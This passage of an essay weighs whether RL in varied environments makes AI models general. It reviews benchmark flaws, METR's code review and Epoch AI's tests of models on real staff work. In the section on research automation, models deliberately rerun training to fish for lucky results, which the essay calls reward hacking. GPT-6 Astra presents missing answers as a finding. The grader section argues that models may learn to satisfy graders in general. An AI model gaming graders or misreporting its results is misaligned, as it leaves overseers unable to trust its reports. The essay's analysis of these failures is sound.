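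The finished model, which trained on the full set of varied tasks, gives better evidence about transfer to tasks unlike those in training. Its score on a finance test rose from 2% to 34%. Its score on repairing real software, which was not among its training tasks, rose from 10.8% to 18.3%. A model with the same base that trained specifically on software development scored 19.5%. Training on varied other tasks helped nearly as much as that model's specialized training, the kind of result that would support Mechanize's thesis.

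*Echoverse* (2026), a Microsoft Research paper, emphasizes the quality of each environment more than the number of environments. A 9-billion-parameter model's score rose from 36.5% to 67.1% after it trained in 12 simulated web applications. Training in deep versions of the sites improved the model, but training in shallow versions of the same sites made it worse. Two of the 12 environments each focused on many forms of a single kind of control, date pickers in one and nested filters in the other, and the model could then operate these controls in applications it had not seen.

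Consistent effects may matter more than a close resemblance to real products, which could explain why shallow sites did harm while Wang's 57-cent applications helped. Microsoft calls a site deep if actions on it have lasting and consistent effects, so that canceling a meeting removes it from both people's calendars. Actions in Wang's applications have lasting effects too, because every change is stored in a database. Models trained in these applications did better on most tests than models trained with a rival method, in which a language model made up the effects of each action.

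In *AutoEnv*, Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2025) built 36 small game-like worlds and tried several automatic ways to improve an agent. The best single method added about 8 points in a subset of six worlds but only 3 points across all 36. This smaller gain doesn't test the thesis that training in more varied environments makes models more general, because the methods rewrote the agent's prompt or program separately for each world and did not train the model by RL on all of them. The two figures also come from different models. Choosing the best method for each world raised the gain across all 36 to 8.3 points, so how an agent learns from experience still made a large difference.

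Surge AI is the only one of these groups whose business is selling environments. Meta, Microsoft and ByteDance (which co-produced *Agent-World*) develop models and would benefit if cheap environments proved to be enough.

### Whether people simply learn better

Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs Safe Superintelligence, thinks the problem is more basic than a lack of data. He told Dwarkesh Patel in November 2025 that models generalize dramatically worse than people. He compared two students of competitive programming. One practices for 10,000 hours and memorizes every technique, while the other practices for 100 hours and also does well. Sutskever expects the second to have the better career and thinks today's models resemble the first.

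The second student got further on much less practice without a broader course. This weakens a reply the founders could make, that the first student needed one. Sutskever also has a reply to the evolutionary explanation that Erdil gave in 2024. Evolution may have prepared people to see and walk, but they also learn mathematics and programming quickly and reliably, and these skills are too recent for evolution to have shaped. He takes this as a sign that people have a better learning algorithm in general.

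Mechanize's founders concede that the brain learns more efficiently than AI models. The dispute is over whether enough varied practice can make up for the difference. *DIVE* shows that it can to some extent in small models, but not that any affordable amount of practice would close the gap with people.

Patel made a related argument in a December 2025 essay, although he is an investor in Mechanize. AI companies pay for environments that teach models to use a web browser or build a financial model in Excel. People don't need to rehearse every program they may one day use, and much of their value to an employer comes from not needing a training course for each small part of their job. Patel argued that preparing models for each skill is pointless if they will soon learn on the job as people do, and that if they won't, they are still far from replacing workers.

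In their essays, the founders expect environments to give a model enough variety to start learning new work on the job, but not to cover every skill.

The experiments above can't settle this, because they test models on unfamiliar tasks without measuring how quickly the models improve with experience. A better test would put two differently trained models into a new job for a month and compare how much each learned.

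### How much a grade can teach

Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, gives a mathematical reason to expect RL to produce narrow skills. In *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025), he compares how much information a model can receive per token in pretraining and in RL. In pretraining, each token provides at most about 16 bits, enough to pick one item from a vocabulary of roughly 100,000. Ord estimates that this falls to about 3 bits late in pretraining, because a well-trained model can already guess much of the text.

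In RL with pass-or-fail grading, the model produces a whole attempt before it receives one grade. If it succeeds with probability p, the grade carries

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) bits.

A pass/fail result provides at most 1 bit of information per attempt when the model has a 50% chance of success, and 0.14 bits when it has a 2% chance. For an attempt of 10,000 tokens, the maximum is 0.0001 bits per token. For an attempt of a million tokens, it is one millionth of a bit per token, about three million times less than in pretraining. Ord thinks a million tokens is a reasonable guess for tasks at the limit of what OpenAI's o3 can do.

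This weakens the comparison with GPT-3 that Mechanize uses to estimate how much practice a model needs. Ten thousand years of task-time is about 11 million day-long tasks. Mechanize's figures imply 320 attempts per task, so pass-or-fail grades would provide at most 3.5 billion bits of information. GPT-3's 300 billion tokens, at 3 bits each, provided about 900 billion. Month-long tasks would make the total task-time easier to build but reduce the maximum to 0.18 billion bits.

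Ord warns against reading too much into such numbers. They are upper limits on what a model could learn, and some information is more useful than other information. A model nearly always benefits from learning whether an attempt succeeded, but rarely from learning the exact wording of a hasty forum comment. Partial credit can also carry more than one bit. RL starts from a pretrained model, so it may only have to make existing skills more likely to appear, which takes less information than teaching them from scratch. The founders also want to begin with examples from human professionals, and imitation gives the model something to learn from every token.

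Ord's best guess is that RL's inefficiency limits its breadth, so a model gets very good at what it practices but gains few unplanned abilities elsewhere. He points to Google DeepMind's early Atari agents, for which training on one game usually interfered with learning another. The losses that Liu and colleagues measured fit this account. The *DIVE* model fits it less well, since RL continued to improve its average score on unfamiliar tests.

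The performance of new commercial models doesn't easily show which account is right. A new model may perform better on unfamiliar work than its predecessor because of its environments, its pretraining, or the two combined, since a stronger base model succeeds at more tasks and so can improve more from RL.

### What carries over

A higher score on unfamiliar tasks doesn't show what the model has learned. After training in the computer shop, GLM 4.6 averaged 33 turns per Toolathlon task, up from 28, and the share of tasks it solved in all three runs rose from 9% to 18%. It may have learned to keep going and check its work, which would help on almost any task.

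Unwanted behavior can carry over too. The 8-billion-parameter model that Wang and colleagues trained fell from 76% to 71% on tests where it should decline to use a tool. They think this happened because their reward for correctly formatted tool calls always encouraged the model to call one.

For a fixed amount of computing power, RL in more varied environments should favor strategies that work across environments over tricks that work in only one.

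As a simplified example, suppose training consists of 1,000 attempts. In a single environment, a trick that works only there can earn a reward up to 1,000 times. If the attempts are spread evenly over 100 environments, the same trick can earn a reward at most 10 times, while a strategy that works everywhere can still earn one up to 1,000 times. Training therefore reinforces the general strategy far more.

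This is close to the founders' reason for expecting variety to produce general skills. Careful planning works in every environment, but so does figuring out what the grader rewards and supplying it, because every RL environment has a grader.

A model could therefore pass the test at the start of this section for a reason that doesn't support Mechanize's thesis. Benchmarks also have graders, so a model that has learned to satisfy graders in general may do well on many benchmarks it has never seen. It could still fail to do what a customer wants if no grader measures that. Adding environments would not fix this unless their graders reward what the customer wants, which is hardest to arrange for the loosely specified work that the founders most want to automate.

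## What Epoch AI found about benchmark scores and useful work

A benchmark's designers have to give every model the same task and score the results cheaply, so they prefer tasks that are short, fully specified, self-contained and easy to grade. An office worker, by contrast, may have to find out what a client wants, search old files for the relevant facts, and redo the work when the client changes his mind. This difference helps explain why models with excellent scores can still need the close supervision that Erdil and colleagues described.

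Epoch AI has studied this gap by inspecting well-known benchmarks task by task and by giving models work that its own staff normally do. It publishes formal reports and a newsletter, *Gradient Updates*, whose posts express the writers' views and not necessarily those of Epoch AI as a whole. Erdil's 2024 essay and Barber and Denain's interviews with people who build environments appeared in the newsletter.

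In 2025 writers in the newsletter argued that benchmarks were a poor guide to AI's economic effects because researchers had underestimated how fast AI would improve. Around 2016, few people working on language models expected them to do useful jobs, so cheap and simple tests seemed good enough. If the writers were right, the high scores partly reflect easy tests, and the same models would score lower on more realistic ones.

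### What two popular benchmarks contain

SWE-bench Verified is a coding benchmark whose scores AI companies routinely reported when they released new models. Its 500 tasks come from real problem reports, mostly about bugs, for 12 public Python programs. The model receives the report and the code from before the fix, and writes its own fix. The grader then runs tests that failed because of the bug, along with others that should still pass.

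Brand and Denain (2025), in *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, found that most of the benchmark's tasks are small. Annotators estimated that an experienced engineer could complete 39% of them in under 15 minutes and another 52% within an hour. Only three would take more than four hours. METR timed engineers on four of the "under 15 minutes" tasks, and they needed 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes, so the estimates may be too low. Nearly half of the tasks involve one program, the web framework Django. Half of the tasks are based on reports from 2020 or earlier, so models have probably seen the code, and perhaps the fixes, in training.

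Brand and Denain estimated the error rate by examining 40 of the 85 tasks that none of five leading systems had solved. They judged 14 faulty, which suggests that 5–10% of the whole benchmark is faulty. They also found that scores depended heavily on the scaffold, the software that gives a model its tools and instructions. One version of DeepSeek-R1 scored 33% with Epoch AI's scaffold and 57.6% with the one DeepSeek used. Some of a model's apparent weakness at work may therefore come from how an employer has connected it to its tools.

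Brand and Denain concluded that a near-perfect score on SWE-bench Verified would show that models can fix small and medium problems in Python programs on their own, but not that they can design a system or work out a vague request. The benchmark has since lost much of its value even for measuring that narrower ability. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes it as increasingly contaminated, meaning its tasks have leaked into training data, and Epoch AI now labels it "Flawed" on its *SWE-bench Verified* page.

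OSWorld tests whether a model can use a computer. It has 361 tasks on a Linux machine, such as adding page numbers to a document or duplicating two slides. One Epoch AI reviewer inspected every task, and a second checked a sample. Half of the tasks take six actions or fewer, and most would take a person only a few minutes. About 15% need only typed commands, and in another 30% a model can replace much of the clicking with a Python script. A higher score may therefore mean that a model has become better at programming.

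About a tenth of the tasks have serious errors. In one, the user asks the model to zoom out "a little bit" from a spreadsheet shown at 260%, and the grader accepts any lower zoom, even an unreadable 10%. Other instructions are so ambiguous that the two reviewers disagreed about what they meant. Scores had risen from under 10% to almost 70% by the time of the review, but the benchmark's developers keep correcting the tasks, and part of the rise may come from those corrections.

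Its successor, OSWorld 2.0, has 108 tasks that take a skilled person a median of about 1.6 hours. According to Epoch AI's *OSWorld 2.0* page, each task averages about 27 checkpoints, and a model completes the task only if it passes them all. A model with an independent 95% chance of passing each of 27 checkpoints would complete only 25% of the tasks. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement reports a score of 72.6% for that model. If this score includes partial credit, Astra completes a smaller share of the tasks.

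The paper that introduced the benchmark, *OSWorld2.0*, found that agents lost track of constraints, missed information that arrived halfway through a task, guessed when they should have asked the user, and did not check their work, but rarely failed at clicking or coding. Mechanize hopes to train away similar weaknesses.

### Code that passes the tests and code that people accept

METR's *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) assessed the quality of models' code separately from the quality of the grader. (A PR, or pull request, is a proposed change to a program.) METR collected code that had passed SWE-bench Verified's tests in Epoch AI's runs, then paid four people who maintain three of the benchmark's programs to review the changes as they would any other contribution. The changes covered 95 of the benchmark's 500 tasks.

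The maintainers would have turned down many of the models' changes, even though the tasks were small. The human fixes in METR's sample changed about 17 lines on average, compared with more than 500 in an earlier METR study, so the models' trouble meeting maintainers' standards isn't confined to large projects.

There were only four reviewers, and maintainers can disagree about whether to accept a change. A fair comparison also has to allow for the comments and revisions that a human author's code would normally go through. Even so, a company that relied on the test results would overestimate how much work the model had saved.

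### Freelance projects and office tasks

Newer benchmarks use longer tasks from a wider range of jobs. Brand and Burnham (2026) reviewed three of them for Epoch AI in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* The Remote Labor Index, from the Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI, consists of projects that freelancers had already completed for clients on the website Upwork. OpenAI's GDPval and Mercor's APEX-Agents use tasks that professionals wrote for the benchmarks.

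| Benchmark | Tasks | Average time for a person | How people or models grade it | Best score in February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remote Labor Index | 240 projects, mostly design, video and audio | 29 hours | Experts decide whether the result is at least as good as the freelancer's | 4% |
| APEX-Agents | 480 tasks in banking, consulting and law | 2 hours | An AI judge checks a list of criteria | 30% |
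| GDPval | 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations | 7 hours | Experts compare the result with a professional's | 74%, counting ties |

One Remote Labor Index project is to make a 3D model of a set of earbuds and five short animations of its features, which took the freelancer 60 hours. Another is to arrange *Singing in the Rain* for particular instruments. The original clients paid $600 per project on average.

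Claude Opus 4.6 set the 4% score. Several generations of models have since overtaken it, so the figure dates from early 2026 and is weak evidence of what models can do now. It probably understated their ability even then, because programs such as Photoshop do not run on the Linux computer that the models used, and in another setup they had to rely on a separate video generator that drew text badly. The developers had already relaxed a one-hour time limit and installed more software before testing the previous model, Opus 4.5, but it also scored only 4%.

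The scores don't track task length. Models did much better on GDPval's seven-hour tasks than on APEX-Agents' two-hour tasks, which were designed to be hard for AI and placed among irrelevant files. The kind of output also matters, since GDPval tasks mostly require documents and spreadsheets, while Remote Labor Index tasks require images, sound and 3D models.

None of the three benchmarks lets the model ask the client a question or revise its work after feedback. Brand and Burnham therefore expect high scores to mean that workers can hand separate pieces of a job to a model and spend more time planning and checking, not that the model can replace them.

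### One scale for many benchmarks

Because benchmarks differ in difficulty and go out of date, Epoch AI merges many of them into the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The approach resembles one from educational testing, where examiners need to compare students who sat different exams. In a standard version, each model has an ability C, and each benchmark has a difficulty D and a slope a, which sets how steeply scores rise with ability. The predicted score is

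1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D))).

A computer searches for the values that best reproduce all the known scores. On an imaginary benchmark with D = 150 and a = 0.2, a model with an ability of 150 would score 50%, one with 160 would score 88%, and one with 170 would score 98%. The first ten points of ability add 38 percentage points to the score, and the next ten add only 10. By then the score has little room left to rise, but harder benchmarks can still distinguish the models.

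A single number describes a model well only if models that do well on one benchmark also tend to do well on the others. This is mostly true of the leading models. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives GPT-6 Astra an ECI of 166 and Claude Fable 5.1 an ECI of 164. Astra's separate score for mathematics, 170, was a record, but its software engineering score was 164, below Fable 5.1's 167.

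The order of the models is more reliable than the distances between them. In *The Price of Intelligence*, Zhu (2026) built a similar scale from 4,605 benchmark scores to measure how fast the price of AI of a given quality was falling. Removing the benchmarks flagged for contamination left the ranking almost unchanged, with a correlation of 0.998, but it changed the estimated yearly fall in price by 0.49 log points, compared with an original estimate of only 0.73.

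A strong common factor in benchmark scores might seem to count against Mechanize's view that models need practice in many separate skills. If one underlying ability drives every score, there may be little reason to build an environment for each kind of work.

This argument is flawed because scores can rise together without any transfer. Suppose a laboratory adds 1,000 mathematics tasks, 1,000 coding tasks and 1,000 web-browsing tasks to its training every year, and practice in one subject doesn't improve the others. Each new model would still be better than the last at all three, so a comparison of the models would show a strong common factor even though the skills were separate. Better pretraining could produce the same pattern, and the index alone can't show which was the cause.

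The common factor rules out an extreme version of this view, in which a model could be the best in the world at software and hopeless at mathematics. It is much weaker evidence about work that no benchmark covers, because laboratories have little reason to prepare models for that work and there are no scores to correlate.

Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that within six months the best models went from struggling to beat the card game *Slay the Spire* to winning more than 90% of runs at its basic difficulty. But advice about the game is all over the internet, so these wins don't meet Besiroglu's test of finishing a new game that has no tutorials.

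### Epoch AI's own work

In February 2026 Anson Ho, a researcher at Epoch AI, tried to get AI to do parts of his job. One task, described in Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?*, was to rebuild the web interface of an economic model with more than 40 parameters, which is close to a replication task. Ho counted a task as complete only if he would want to use the result. The AI failed every task, though Ho expected it to succeed by the end of the decade.

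Epoch AI then turned this into a larger test, giving six models 11 tasks based on its staff's work, including designing graphics, planning research and drafting short articles. It judged the results by the standards it applies to employees. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, report that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra did best, each meeting 65% of the criteria on average. Both were also at or near the top of the ECI, so in this case the index was a fair guide to which models would do best, though it could not show whether their work would be good enough.

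An employee who handed in any of these results would have had to revise it. The models did better at coding and data analysis than at tasks that required judgment. Astra ran a pilot experiment on other AI models but allowed them too few tokens, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then presented the missing answers as an important finding about those models. Fable 5.1 drew a chart so crowded that it was hard to read, even though it had many examples of Epoch AI's graphics to learn from.

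Such mistakes limit how much time AI saves, because somebody has to find and fix them. Suppose a task takes an employee ten hours. If the model's draft takes four hours to check and another five to repair, the employer saves one hour. Once the work is reliable enough to use without that review, the employer saves nearly ten. Epoch AI saw this happen with the task of making basic charts. Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try, so Epoch AI dropped the task from the test and partly automated that step of its own work.

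Newer models had not changed the overall result by November. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested those two models and four others on real Epoch AI tasks. None met the employee standard, although Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra had the highest ECI scores of any model.

### Inventing a training method

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test of whether a model can carry out a whole research project. Epoch AI asked GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 to invent a way to improve a language model after pretraining. It compared their results with a recent method by human researchers, in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Neither model had seen the researchers' paper. Each had 3,000 hours of GPU time and no internet access.

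Fable 5's method brought no real improvement. Sol's method achieved 35% of the human method's gain on a generous reading, but it made training much slower. When Epoch AI compared the methods at similar running times and excluded gains from outside the task's scope, the figure fell to 15%.

Both models inflated their results by repeating nearly identical training runs so that one would eventually score well by chance. Their reasoning shows that this was deliberate. Fable 5 wrote that its reruns were "purely to fish for better checkpoints". This is probably reward hacking, and it means a person would have to check everything the models reported.

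Two newer models had probably been trained on the human paper. GPT-6 Astra scored highest by rebuilding part of the published method, without citing its source. Fable 5.1 tried the method and dropped it after several bad results. Neither did as well as the original, so coming up with the idea was not the only obstacle.

The human standard is high because Epoch AI chose a method that had worked well enough to publish, and many human projects with the same budget would have failed. A single project also can't show how good models are at research in general. Owen and Bye add that recent models do far better than those of a year earlier.

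### Where the gap comes from

Slow adoption can explain some of the missing economic effect. Messer (2026) argues in *AI is everywhere except in the GDP numbers* that productivity figures won't show the AI boom until companies stop using AI mainly to cut costs and start building with it. Zhu offers another reason for the delay, which is that completed tasks have stopped getting cheaper. Token prices have fallen, but reasoning models use so many more tokens that the savings are offset.

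Reluctant managers and old-fashioned procedures can't explain why models did badly when Epoch AI gave them the work directly. When Fable 5.1 could make an acceptable chart, Epoch AI soon put it to use, though an institute that studies AI is not a typical employer.

The case that benchmarks measure the wrong thing is strongest for code. METR kept the code the same and changed only the judge, so the difference in results must come from the standard each judge applied. This doesn't explain why the models write code that maintainers reject. Erdil attributes it to training on tasks whose tests rewarded the wrong things. If he is right, the training environments share the benchmark's flaw, and METR's result supports both the poor measurement and the poor training explanations.

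Models' low scores on the Remote Labor Index are harder to explain by what benchmarks leave out. Its projects are as self-contained as GDPval's, but models did far worse on them in February 2026. The models lacked suitable tools, the ability to work with images and sound, or both. A shortage of training environments for design work would produce such a result, but so would weak pretraining on images.

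Learning on the job is the least tested of the explanations. Fable 5.1 made a crowded chart, while an Epoch AI designer given the same task made a clean, simple one. This suggests that Fable 5.1 learned little from the examples it received. But the designer may have had months of practice and comments from colleagues, so the comparison isn't fair.

Mechanize's explanation predicts that models will do best where practice is easy to grade, and Hong and colleagues found that they do. But almost any account in which RL teaches mainly what its graders can measure predicts the same result, including one in which no affordable number of environments would be enough. A stronger test would be to train a model on graphics and research tasks from other organizations and then evaluate it on Epoch AI's. A large improvement would suggest that the model had lacked practice and that practice carries over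 to another organization's tasks.

It also matters whether the gap is growing. Windows on Theory's *Thoughts by a non-economist on AI and economics* (2025) suggests that the messiness of real work may reduce the length of tasks a model can handle by a constant factor compared with benchmarks. Performance on real work would then lag behind benchmark performance but improve at the same rate. If models could handle work tasks only 1/33 as long as benchmark tasks, and both lengths doubled every four months, the lag would be about five doublings, or 20 months. General progress would then reach office work without training environments built specially for it.

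Naam (2026), however, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared the length of tasks that models complete 80% of the time inside OpenAI and Google with estimates based on benchmarks. The estimates were 33 and 41 times as long. He also found that the length of tasks that models could complete in OpenAI's internal work grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations from benchmarks implied. A widening gap would fit Mechanize's claim that models are getting better mostly at what they practice.

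But four months is a short period, and Naam's benchmark figures are converted from ECI scores, which are more reliable for ranking models than for measuring the gaps between them. As employees come to trust models, they may also give them harder and vaguer work, which would make progress inside the companies look slower than it is.
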